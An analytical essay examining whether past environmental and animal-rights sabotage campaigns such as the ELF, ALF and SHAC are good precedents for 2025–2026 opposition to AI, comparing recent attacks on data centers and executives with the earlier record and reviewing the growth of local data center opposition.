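# Where environmental and animal-rights sabotage precedents fail to fit AI activism

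## Which sabotage campaigns are cited as precedents, and for what kind of AI activism?

Between the 1980s and the early 2010s, radical environmentalists and animal-rights activists in Britain and the United States carried out hundreds of acts of sabotage, meaning deliberate, unlawful damage to property intended to stop or slow an activity. Their targets were logging, building, fur farming and animal research. People now cite these campaigns in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some fear that opponents of AI will also turn to sabotage, some study whether a few already have, and occasionally someone asks whether they should. The comparison is difficult because "eco-sabotage" and "AI activism" each cover more than one movement.

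### Four campaigns

Disaffected American environmentalists formed Earth First! in 1980 because they thought the existing movement was too ready to compromise. They protested and practiced civil disobedience, mainly against logging, and in 1984 members began spiking trees, which damages the saws used to fell them. This chronology comes from *Eco-protesters now 'eco-terrorists' says FBI*, a repost of an FBI official's 2002 testimony to Congress. Spikers usually gave warnings so that nobody would get hurt. *Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Threatens Terrorist-Style Attack*, from the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks extremism in the United States, reports the timber companies' objection that some spikes would stay in the wood long after the warnings were forgotten. Facing this criticism, Earth First! members began to consider a more moderate approach in the early 1990s.

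Radicals who rejected that moderation left Earth First! and founded the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) in Brighton, England, in 1992. It had no hierarchy. Autonomous cells acted under a shared name and released anonymous statements afterwards. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Earth Liberation Front*, its first American attack was an arson against a US Forest Service truck in Oregon in October 1996. Later fires hit research laboratories, homes and businesses. The best-known one, at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in October 1998, was a protest against the resort's expansion into lynx habitat and did about $12 million of damage. Attacks fell sharply after 2005, while a federal investigation called Operation Backfire was breaking up the most active American network.

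The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) grew out of a British group, the Band of Mercy, two of whose members went to prison in 1975 for firebombing a research center that operated on live animals. One of them, Ronnie Lee, then co-founded the ALF, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eco-Terrorism*. ALF activists oppose the use of animals in laboratories and the fur trade, and have raided both, releasing animals, destroying equipment and setting fires. Industry bodies estimated that ALF actions cost the American fur industry and medical research more than $45 million over the ten years to 2002. Those bodies represented the victims, so the figure may well be too high.

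ELF and ALF cells overlapped in membership, and most totals combine them. The FBI attributed about 600 criminal acts between 1996 and 2002, and more than $42 million in damage, to the two groups. Most of the acts were less serious than arson. The usual count for arson and bombing alone, 239 attacks from 1995 to 2010, comes from *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (2013) by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, a 2026 history for a homeland-security readership, gives a total of "over 189" across three decades, which is hard to reconcile with either number. It records no deaths from ELF or ALF attacks.

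Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) had a much narrower aim. Three British activists started it in November 1999 to close one company, Huntingdon Life Sciences, Europe's largest contract animal-testing laboratory, after undercover footage of its staff mistreating beagles aired on television. SHAC became known for secondary targeting, which means pressuring a company's banks, insurers, customers and suppliers instead of the company itself. The pressure ranged from lawful protest to harassment and threats. Militants in and around the campaign also attacked people. In 2001, three masked men beat Huntingdon's British managing director outside his home. British courts jailed 13 SHAC members in 2009 and 2010. The term "sabotage campaign" fits SHAC only loosely, since property damage was just one of its tactics and probably not the main one.

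American officials called these campaigns terrorism. Jarboe (2002), of the FBI, used that label before a House subcommittee in *The Threat of Eco-Terrorism*, and Lewis (2005), also of the FBI, told senators that the ALF, the ELF and SHAC were among the most serious domestic terrorist threats of the day. *Eco-Terrorism* more guardedly describes the saboteurs as people whom the government and the media characterize as terrorists. The label matters for comparisons with AI activism because a writer who starts from it has partly decided the comparison before making it.

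### Four kinds of opposition to AI

Catastrophic-risk activists campaign against advanced AI because it might kill or disempower humanity. Well-known groups include PauseAI, which wants governments to agree on a halt, and Stop AI, which wants a ban and has used civil disobedience. They mainly oppose the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote the first book-length academic study of violence against technology, lists existential risk among the concerns that many legal, non-violent actors raise. He wants officials to engage with these people rather than treat them as extremists.

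Data center opposition is local, and it is by far the broadest of the four kinds. Residents fight a particular building over power bills, water, noise, land and pollution, and they need not have any view about superintelligence. Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, counted $98 billion worth of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, found that the opposition began with economic, environmental and quality-of-life worries, to which a wider anger at corporations is being added. It also found that physical sabotage was the most common threat online. Threats are easy to make, though, and very few angry residents become attackers. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a councilman who had backed a data center. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) points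 out that many of his constituents had spoken out against the project and only one person turned to violence.

Anarchist anti-technology cells have different concerns. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) cites examples including the cell that set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at Meudon, France, in November 2025, and Germany's Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), which has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. Their statements are about surveillance, weapons, borders and the ruin of nature. They are angry about the control that states and "techno-elites" already exercise through machines, and an AI escaping human control is not their main worry.

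Lone attackers are another kind. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026, and investigators found writings in which he warned of human extinction. The Indianapolis gunman left a note against data centers. If the allegations hold up, the two men both acted alone but had little else in common. "Lone attacker" describes how someone is organized, while the other labels describe what people want, so the four kinds partly overlap. A lone attacker usually takes his grievance from one of the larger groups, though most of its members would want nothing to do with him.

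Researchers use "anti-technology extremism" as an umbrella term for violence against technology as a system, whatever the attacker's wider politics. According to Lubrano, its adherents see technology as a "mega-machine" of interdependent parts in which humans are cogs, and they want to eradicate it. He sorts their fears into material (jobs, inequality), ontological (loss of meaning and human agency) and existential (threats to humanity or nature). AI raises all three, which helps explain why it has become such a prominent target. But someone who wants frontier AI stopped may have no objection to vaccines, trains or ordinary laptops, and it is not obvious from what investigators found that Moreno-Gama saw technology as a mega-machine. Lubrano still includes the attack on Altman, as the act of an individual without ties to a particular ideology or network. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May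 Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), which Jordyn Abrams wrote for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, instead separates ideologies whose end goal is wholly technological, such as destroying AI or the entire industrial system, from movements that show some hostility to technology but have a different main goal.

Other analysts hesitate to call this a movement yet. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that two incidents do not establish a movement, and HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* says it may be too early to speak of organized anti-AI violence. Conflating the different kinds of AI activism already has practical effects. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement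 document showing that police scan social media for posts against AI data centers. Most people who write such posts are part of the lawful, local opposition.

### Who draws the comparison, and why

Most writers who cite the earlier campaigns do so to assess a threat. In April 2026, a terrorism scholar writing for counterterrorism practitioners placed the ELF's arsons and the ALF's attacks on university researchers in one sequence with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, and Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose mail bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. He argued that in each case people blamed a technology for a concentrated harm, believed official channels were closed, and had somebody or something visible enough to hold responsible. He offered this as a framework for noticing trouble early and said it was not a forecast. In *Will AI Concerns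 Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, McCabe (2026) asks how new terrorist causes have emerged in the past and what that history suggests for AI.

Lubrano instead cites Kaczynski, the Italian anarchists who shot a nuclear executive in 2012, and a Mexican eco-extremist network that killed a nanotechnology scientist in 2011. The ELF and the ALF hardly appear. He complains that existing databases classify anti-technology attacks, often even Kaczynski's, under headings such as "radical environmentalist". HSToday does put the ELF and the ALF at the head of the anti-technology tradition, but it concedes that eco-radicals oppose technology primarily for ecological reasons. Some of the apparent connection between eco-sabotage and attacks on AI may therefore come from how people have classified the cases.

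Advocates have drawn the parallel too, though rarely. In 2023, in an online discussion among effective altruists (a movement concerned with doing the most good, in which AI risk is a major cause), someone asked why nobody was taking direct action to pause AI development. The post listed nine possible tactics. Most were along the lines of pickets, strikes and slow marches, but the last was sabotage of computing infrastructure "on the model of ecotage" (environmental sabotage). The idea was that disruption would force the public to face the issue, and governments would then impose a moratorium. A reader objected that this looked like a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which many people each judge whether a risky act would help, any one of them can go ahead, and the most optimistic person acts even when nearly everyone else thinks the act harmful. The reader also noted that experts broadly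 agree that more carbon dioxide is bad, but have no such agreement about extinction from AI.

Rinehart (2026), in *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling*, an opinion piece for the American Enterprise Institute, takes the attacks seriously but doubts the historical comparisons people make, writing that this is not the Luddites' era. The Luddites are an older precedent than the ELF, but the same doubt applies fairly easily to both.

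Writers often don't specify which precedent is supposed to fit which kind of opposition to AI. The anarchist cells are organized most like the ELF and the ALF, in small, leaderless groups that claim responsibility anonymously. The residents who fight a data center have a grievance more like that of Earth First! defending a particular forest. Catastrophic-risk activists resemble SHAC in concentrating on a handful of named companies, though not in their conduct. The lone attackers have no good counterpart among the four campaigns and are closer to Kaczynski. Anyone who claims that "AI activism" will follow "the ELF" needs to specify which activism they mean, because evidence about one pairing is of little use in judging another.

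### What a precedent has to show

People who fear sabotage and people tempted by it both assume the same chain of steps when they draw practical lessons from these cases. A harm moves people to act, they attack a target, the attack raises the target's costs, those costs make it withdraw, and its withdrawal reduces the harm. A precedent carries over to AI only if every step holds there too.

The animal-rights record shows that a campaign can achieve most of its intermediate aims and still leave its final result uncertain. Before SHAC, two of its founders had campaigned against Hill Grove, an English farm that bred cats for laboratories, and the farm closed after two years. Whether this reduced the number of cats sent to laboratories depends on replaceability, meaning how quickly and cheaply others can take over the work of a lost site, person or company. SHAC's campaign against Huntingdon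 raised the company's costs but did not close it. Huntingdon lost its place on the New York and London stock exchanges within a few months, then moved its headquarters to the United States, found a $15 million loan and continued testing.

Blocking one AI project may not slow AI development overall. Frontier labs depend on compute, the processing power that trains and runs their models, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. If opponents block a data center in one county, the developer may build it in another, or a competitor abroad may build it instead. This is called displacement. Developers and countries also feel pressure to continue because their rivals will, a pattern called race dynamics. Animal-testing companies had competitors too, so the difference is one of degree, and its size is an empirical question.

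The analogy can be likely to fail even if each of its steps is fairly plausible. As an illustration, if each of five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole analogy has only about a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵).

Militants can also hope to succeed by means other than raising the target's costs. The radical flank effect is the way a movement's militants raise or lower support for its moderates. A firebombing, for example, might make a petition look reasonable or discredit everyone who signed it. The 2023 post relied on a related idea, since its author hoped to influence governments rather than bankrupt anyone. Other attackers try to inspire imitators, a strategy anarchists have long called propaganda of the deed. According to Lubrano, Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing he "must lead by example". The success of such an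 attack depends far more on how many people copy it than on the target's financial losses.

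## How do the attacks linked to AI so far compare with the earlier campaigns?

The earlier campaigns involved hundreds of incidents, and courts have tested parts of that record. The attacks linked to AI are still few enough to describe one at a time, and the evidence about them comes mainly from anonymous statements and prosecutors' allegations. In the best known of these attacks, the accused man has pleaded not guilty. A comparison can therefore show which of the older patterns have recurred, but the evidence is too limited to support much of a conclusion about rates or trends.

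### The earlier record in numbers

The longest count is in a 2026 review of sabotage against American infrastructure, written by an Air Force officer who teaches political science. He used terrorism databases, government reports and federal court records to compile 194 attacks and foiled plots on US soil between 1970 and mid-2025. He included not only critical infrastructure such as the power grid, but also commercial and industrial property that supports or symbolizes an industry, such as a ski resort.

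| Period | Environmental and animal-rights | Far-right, anti-government and accelerationist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1980s | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| 1990s | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| 2000s | 45 | 1 | 46 |
| 2010s | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 2020 to mid-2025 | 7 | 31 | 38 |
| All | 142 | 52 | 194 |

Nearly three quarters of the environmental and animal-rights incidents fall in the 1990s and 2000s, with a peak between 1998 and 2001. From 2010 the balance reverses, and the second column accounts for 45 of the 62 cases. Some of the attackers in that column are accelerationists, who use violence to hasten the breakdown of society. They mostly attack the electric grid and seem less worried than the eco-saboteurs were about killing someone.

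The table understates how active the ELF and the ALF were. START counted 239 arsons and bombings alone in 16 years (about 15 a year), more than this dataset's total for five and a half decades. Many of those attacks hit targets outside the review's definition. The review also warns that open sources miss incidents, that motives are often ambiguous, and that public records cover recent foiled plots far better than those of the 1970s. This uneven coverage of foiled plots probably makes the rise in the second column look steeper than it was. The data cover only the United States and stop in mid-2025, so they include none of the AI-linked attacks described below.

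The first column rises from three incidents to 17 to 60, and the handful of attacks linked to AI could be the start of a similar rise. But people look up the 1970s figure only because a wave followed, and nobody keeps a table of the causes that produced three attacks and then stopped. The column therefore can't show how often a few early attacks lead to many more.

The infrastructure review gives the FBI's total for ELF and ALF damage as more than $43 million from about 600 acts between 1996 and 2002, which averages roughly $70,000 an act. That average is a poor guide to individual acts, because the Vail fire alone accounts for more than a quarter of the total. START's researchers classed 42% of the arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010 as causing substantial or very substantial loss. The industry estimate of $45 million for the ALF alone is higher than the FBI's figure for both groups,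 but it covers ten years rather than seven. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count some fires twice.

These sums look small next to the losses from some recent anti-technology sabotage in Europe. Lubrano reports that in 2024 an attack by the Vulkangruppe stopped production at Tesla's factory in Grünheide for several days. Tesla put the damage at "several hundred million euros". Like the fur and research industries, Tesla was estimating its own losses, and it presumably counted lost production as well as physical damage. Still, even if the FBI's figure is doubled for inflation, this one attack may have cost more than all those by the two American groups over seven years. That probably reflects the cost of idling a large factory more than any difference in militancy.

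Histories of the ELF and the ALF record no deaths from their attacks, despite the large number of them. According to the infrastructure review, few of the attacks were meant to harm anyone, the attackers generally struck when buildings were empty, and their statements presented arson as a way to impose costs and deter particular practices. Some luck must also have been involved, because a fire in an empty building can still kill a watchman or a firefighter. The record covers only those two groups, so it leaves out the masked men who beat Huntingdon's managing director in 2001 and the threats that surrounded the SHAC campaign.

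### Four attacks, and how much anyone has proved

The earliest of the four attacks was the November 2025 arson at the AI campus construction site in Meudon. An anarchist cell claimed responsibility and accused the data center company Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, saying that it works with the military industries behind AI-driven border surveillance and weapons used in Gaza. Nobody disputes that there was a fire, but the evidence that this cell set it is the cell's own statement.

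Two months later, in January 2026, an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe claimed it as resistance to the fossil fuel industry and to AI's energy-intensive data centers. Only the group's explanation links the attack to AI. About 96% of the premises that lost power were homes, whose occupants presumably had no part in bringing data centers to Germany.

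The first American case was the shooting at the home of Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson on 6 April 2026, while his child was in the house. CBS News published Gibson's photographs of the bullet holes and of a note outside his front door that read "No Data Centers". Police called the shooting isolated and targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation, but in the days afterwards they had not identified a suspect. The note was therefore the only public evidence of motive, and it was an assumption that one person acted alone. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) describes local opposition to data centers as widespread and staunch, and this as the first time it had turned violent. Gibson said he still supported the data center project, so if the shooter wanted to change his mind, the attack failed.

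Four days later, someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was injured. The authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb that set an outside gate alight, and that less than an hour later he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away (Associated Press, 2026). Prosecutors also say he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses and told guards at the headquarters that he wanted to kill everyone inside (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

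Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) lists attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device among the state charges. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. In July a judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial.

According to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, the district attorney called the attack an attempt to kill Altman for his work on AI, and cited documents in which Moreno-Gama expressed hatred of both AI and Altman. His public defender emphasized that nobody was hurt, and by July she was saying that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The court also heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), although the defense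 was not pursuing that for the time being. If the defense is right, the case is weaker evidence about where AI activism is heading, but it is still some evidence, because a man in a psychotic state can take his target and his reasons from other people's political arguments.

It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes police efforts to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the search shows that police had not settled on the lone-attacker description two months after the attack.

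The number of attacks linked to AI depends on the rule for including them. The four above qualify because someone's words link each of them to AI or data centers. Lubrano describes others that could qualify under a looser rule. On 7 April 2026, anarchist cells attacked the building site of a university technology center in Pisa and electrical facilities in central France, and their statements were about technology, research and war. In 2025, anarchists cut power to tens of thousands of households around the Adlershof technology park near Berlin for days. In 2022, others sabotaged the power supply in Grenoble to target two microelectronics and semiconductor companies. Including every attack connected to the technology behind AI could make the list several times as long, even if no new attacks had occurred. According to Lubrano, no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists,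 and he wants researchers to recode the cases in existing databases. Until they do, any claim that attacks on AI are rising will mostly reflect which attacks the person making it chose to count.

### Where the old patterns recur

The Meudon arson is the closest match to the ELF's attacks. A small cell burned an unfinished building that it considered part of a harmful industry and then explained itself anonymously, much as ELF cells did at Vail and at American housing developments. Turning to a new technology also has a precedent, since the ELF went from attacking the logging industry to destroying genetically modified crops at university research farms. The grievances differ, however, since the ELF wrote about forests and animals and the Meudon cell about war and borders.

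The grievance behind the Berlin attack is closer to the ELF's, but the target is not. The Vulkangruppe said it wanted to protect the Earth and those who live on it, as an ELF cell might have. But ELF cells generally burned the thing they objected to, whereas the Berlin attack cut electricity to a whole district to hit data centers that might be affected along with everyone else. That choice of target puts it with accelerationist attacks. The infrastructure review treats targeting as one of the main differences between eco-saboteurs, who usually picked commercial sites tied to a specific complaint, and accelerationists, who prefer systems that everybody depends on.

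Whether it belongs there by intention is less clear. Lubrano thinks that anti-technology attacks on infrastructure follow an accelerationist logic and aim to hasten the collapse of technological civilization. The review uses a stricter standard, counting a case as accelerationist only where the perpetrators' own words or the court papers showed that aim. One plotter in its data said that she and her partner would "completely destroy this whole city", whereas the Vulkangruppe's stated aim was to disrupt two industries. The distinction matters for predicting what would end such attacks, because a group that wants a particular project stopped may go away once it is, while a group that wants collapse has no demand that anybody could meet.

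Neither American case looks much like the ELF's attacks. Both targets were homes, and prosecutors say that in one case the aim was to kill. The nearest parallel among the older campaigns is the violence around SHAC, where militants targeted named individuals because of their role in a company. Moreno-Gama seems to have had a newer model in mind. Lubrano reports that he had called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare.

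The two sets of attackers also organized and explained themselves differently. ELF communiqués used a name that anyone could adopt for the next fire, which let the movement continue for years without a membership list. The European cells still work that way. The three-word note in Indianapolis named no group, and Moreno-Gama does not appear to claim to represent an organization in the writings investigators found. Without a shared name, such attacks might be harder for others to build on. But Mangione had no organization either, and Lubrano believes Mangione's example influenced the attack on Altman. The Counter Extremism Project sees the American cases as a sign that counterterrorism agencies may struggle to recognize this kind of threat because their categories assume a defined ideology.

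The sharpest contrast is in the rules about harming people. The ELF and the ALF had such rules and mostly kept to them. Whoever fired 13 rounds into a family's house either had none or ignored them. If Moreno-Gama did write in favor of killing, as alleged, he rejected the restraint that allowed the older groups to present themselves as nonviolent. The anarchist cells are harder to compare because their attacks seldom cause casualties, but cutting power to 45,000 homes in January puts sick and elderly people at risk whether or not anyone intends it. The infrastructure review makes the same general point about modern attacks on the grid. A saboteur can check that a lodge is empty before burning it, but can't check that a city district is empty before cutting its power.

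### Do Europeans attack property and Americans attack people?

In the four cases, organized cells in Europe damaged property and claimed responsibility, while attackers in the United States with no known group targeted individuals' homes. If this pattern were real, it would matter to anyone deciding whether to guard buildings or people.

The split by continent rests on four attacks, two in America and two in Europe. If the continent made no difference and two of the four attacks happened to be on homes, there would be six equally likely combinations for which two were on homes. Both would be in America in one of these and in Europe in another, so a perfect split by continent would occur by chance one time in three.

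More cases support the European half. Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up between 26% and 46% of the terrorist attacks that Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted each year from 2023 to 2025, and Lubrano says that most of them hit property or infrastructure. Anarchists also attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities in spring 2025, after a call on anarchist blogs. But these cases are not independent confirmations, because much of this activity comes from one loosely connected milieu with its own traditions, and its habits may not be typical of Europeans in general.

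Older cases in both Europe and America don't fit this pattern. In Europe, Italian anarchists shot a nuclear executive in 2012, and militants beat Huntingdon's managing director. American ELF and ALF cells spent two decades burning buildings without attacking people. A generation ago, the evidence would have supported the opposite rule about as well, that militants attacked people in Britain and property in America.

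The kind of attacker is a more likely explanation. Members of established cells answer to comrades and inherit an idea of which targets are legitimate. They also plan together, so a member with doubts can object. An individual has none of this. The four cases cannot separate the two explanations, because both European attacks came from cells and neither American attack is known to have. Separating them would require cases of American cells or European individuals. One possible European individual is a 26-year-old whom Italian police arrested in Rome on 3 April 2026. They accuse him of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski, and he allegedly urged attacks on major institutions through an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. As far as is publicly known, he had not attacked anyone, so his case does little to separate the explanations.

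News coverage may also explain part of the pattern. Lubrano observes that larger events often crowd low-level sabotage out of the news. Shots at a politician's front door or a firebomb at a famous executive's house make national headlines, while a burned digger at a data center site in a rural American county might get a paragraph in the local paper, with no mention of a motive. If so, Americans could already be sabotaging property without anyone having counted the incidents, and the difference between the continents would be smaller than it appears.

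### Does AI turn anger on visible people?

The terrorism scholar who in April 2026 placed the ELF and Kaczynski in the same lineage as the Luddites also has a theory about whom people angry at AI will attack. He starts from what he calls the accountability gap, which arises because AI systems spread a decision over a long chain of engineers, managers and institutions. A person can therefore suffer serious harm that no identifiable person decided to inflict. A worker can lose a job to an automated system although no executive singled that worker out. An algorithm can refuse someone's benefits claim because of design choices made months earlier by people who knew nothing about the claimant.

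He argues that when nobody specific is responsible, people blame whatever makes the system visible: the chief executives and researchers, the local politicians who approve data centers, and the buildings themselves. Research on political violence suggests that discontent turns into action more readily when there is somebody specific to blame, so without these targets violence might be less likely. He thinks speed makes matters worse, because AI spreads faster than regulators, courts and welfare systems can adjust, and people with a complaint conclude, often correctly in his view, that official channels are closed to them. He thinks this gap distinguishes anger about AI from anger about earlier technologies. Lubrano cites the argument as a reason to expect more attacks of this kind.

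The two American cases illustrate the theory less well than they seem to. In both, the attacker chose a person with a real and well-known part in the activity, and the ordinary account of political violence fully explains that choice. Gibson had publicly backed a particular data center, and Altman runs a company that is building what Moreno-Gama allegedly feared. Somebody who believes that frontier AI will kill everyone can easily name those responsible, just as opponents of animal testing could easily name Huntingdon.

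Meudon is perhaps a better example. The cell blamed a data center company for weapons and border surveillance that other organizations build and use, which looks like anger at distant organizations redirected at a visible building. But SHAC similarly targeted Huntingdon's banks and insurers, and that can be explained without a theory about algorithms. The clearest support for such a theory would be an attack by a person who had lost a job or a benefit to an automated decision and then attacked someone with no part in it. None of the four attacks is known to be of that kind.

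The theory is also hard to contradict, because almost any attack counts in its favor if misdirected anger can land on people, institutions or infrastructure. The article acknowledges some of its limits. It offers a theoretical framework based on historical analogies and early cases, and those cases come from North America, Britain and Western Europe. It neither tests hypotheses on a representative dataset nor predicts how often or when violence will occur. It also raises the base-rate problem, since hundreds of millions of people share the anxieties it describes and fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them when it was written. Its answer is that the grievances are necessary for this violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but a condition that hundreds of millions of people meet can do little to identify the next attacker. The theory might still help to identify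 likely targets, which is the more modest use the article proposes.

To test the accountability gap properly, a researcher would compare attacks over AI with attacks over older technologies and record, for each one, what harm the attacker had in mind and whether the target had caused it. If the gap is real, more of the targets in the AI cases should be people or companies only loosely connected to the harm. The recoding that Lubrano asks for would be a first step, but it would have to cover the target's role as well as the attacker's motive, and four attacks are too few to show a difference.

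## Does it matter whether the harm is visible and local or predicted and global?

People have to believe in a harm before they act against it, and they need much less persuading when they can see it. In 1997 British television showed Huntingdon's staff mistreating beagles, and viewers could be angry without accepting any theory of animal research. Earth First! could take a reporter to a felled forest. The victims were particular dogs and trees, and people generally respond more strongly to a victim they can picture than to a statistic.

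Campaigners could also see when they had won. The closure of Hill Grove, the cat-breeding farm, was a clear result, whatever it did for laboratory cats overall, and two of the campaigners went on to start SHAC. Campaigners could also learn from visible failures what to stop doing.

Catastrophic-risk activists have much less to show. The catastrophe has no victims yet, so they have nothing to film. Experts disagree widely about its probability, and no past case can convince a doubter. If a protest or a law did reduce the risk, there would be no visible event to show that it had worked.

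### Why a prevented catastrophe leaves no trace

A made-up example shows how little anyone could learn from the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a campaign either has no effect or halves it to 5%. An observer starts at even odds on whether the campaign works, and then decades pass without a catastrophe. That outcome had a 95% chance if the campaign worked and a 90% chance if it didn't, so the observer should now put the probability that it worked at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, up from 50%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, cutting the probability to a third, but it would come too late to be useful.

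Activists can observe whether a legislature passes a moratorium or a company halts a project, but not whether these intermediate results make a catastrophe less likely.

This probably makes militancy harder to sustain, because the people who take the risks never see a reward. It also removes a reason to stop. An arsonist who watches a company rebuild the lodge has some reason to think the fire failed, but someone trying to prevent extinction never gets such clear evidence. And if everyone's life is at stake, even a tiny reduction in risk can seem to justify a great deal. Nobody has good evidence on which of these effects is stronger.

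The older movements also sometimes acted on predicted harms. The ELF set the Vail fire because it expected the resort's expansion to harm lynx, and it destroyed genetically modified crops whose dangers were largely predicted. But biologists could count the lynx afterwards. Both disputes were about kinds of harm that people had seen before, and critics would have survived to point out a wrong prediction.

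### Which worries about AI can people check?

AI raises all three of Lubrano's kinds of grievance: material, ontological (about meaning and human agency) and existential (about threats to humanity or nature). These categories describe what is at stake, but not whether anyone can check it. A forecast of mass unemployment is a material grievance about something that hasn't happened. A river that runs low because of a data center would count as a threat to nature, and anyone could go and see it. People can feel an ontological harm in their own lives, although they may struggle to prove it to someone else. Only the threat to humanity as a whole has neither victims nor a comparable case. The claim that AI activism lacks a visible harm is therefore true of catastrophic-risk activism but wrong about most other opposition to AI.

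Data center opposition is the obvious test, since it concerns the same industry and much of the same hardware. It is far larger than the movement against AI extinction risk, as would be expected if people join because of harms they can check.

Residents of Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people where Applied Digital is building a data center, had concrete worries about noise, water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and the town's character, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). Some were also angry about secrecy. Michael Swartz, a software developer, said in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began. The mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with the company two months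 earlier. Swartz was particularly concerned about noise because an elementary school is within a mile or so of the site.

Many of these harms are also predictions, since an unbuilt data center makes no noise. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing earlier newspaper reports, describes how residents of Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, fought a project that would have used three times as much electricity as the rest of the city and stood less than 500 feet from the nearest home. The city adopted a moratorium and the project never went ahead, so the residents won without suffering the harm. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes states and localities that have started to act even earlier, restricting data centers before any developer has proposed one.

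Calling the difference "visible against predicted" is slightly misleading, because Monterey Park's residents were also acting on a forecast. But a skeptical neighbor could check theirs by visiting a data center elsewhere, listening to it and asking the people next door about their bills. If the forecast was wrong, the town would find out soon after the data center opened. Nobody can check the forecast that an AI will escape human control by visiting a place where one already has. Local harm is also easier to prevent, because a city council can refuse a building permit, whereas no existing body can refuse permission for superintelligence everywhere.

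### How large data center opposition has become

In the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of the year, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, in 14 states altogether. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March, according to Fortune (2026).

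The next quarter was quieter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion, still more than half of the large developments it began tracking that quarter. The number of groups had doubled the quarter before but now rose by only ten, to 843, with at least one in every state except Hawaii. Such a sudden slowdown would be odd, so the earlier jump may partly reflect trackers finding groups that already existed. A count of groups is also a poor measure of how many people belong to them. A petition against a Tennessee project drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, which is perhaps better evidence of scale, though signing is easy and people can do it from anywhere.

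Relae, a climate company, found that community opposition had stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their value at $64 billion. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), which draws on the news site's survey of officials, regulatory filings and local media, gives a figure about twice as high for the same quarter.

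| Quarter of 2026 | Count | What it covers | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae, in McLaren | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Third | Heatmap | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

The column of projects can't be read as a trend, because the first two rows include delays and the last two don't. Both third-quarter counts show cancellations rising. According to Heatmap, the projects developers cancelled that quarter were worth more than those cancelled in all of 2025, and about half of the projects that met local resistance in 2026 were cancelled.

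The gap between Relae and Heatmap is harder to explain. Heatmap counts projects that developers cancelled "after sustained local opposition", which could include some that failed for financial reasons as well. It also thinks its own total is too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. The totals over longer periods also differ. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's figure for projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million. This must be a slip for $271 billion, since one quarter alone came to $64 billion. Even the corrected figure, which covers nearly three years, is only slightly more than Heatmap's total for the first nine months of 2026.

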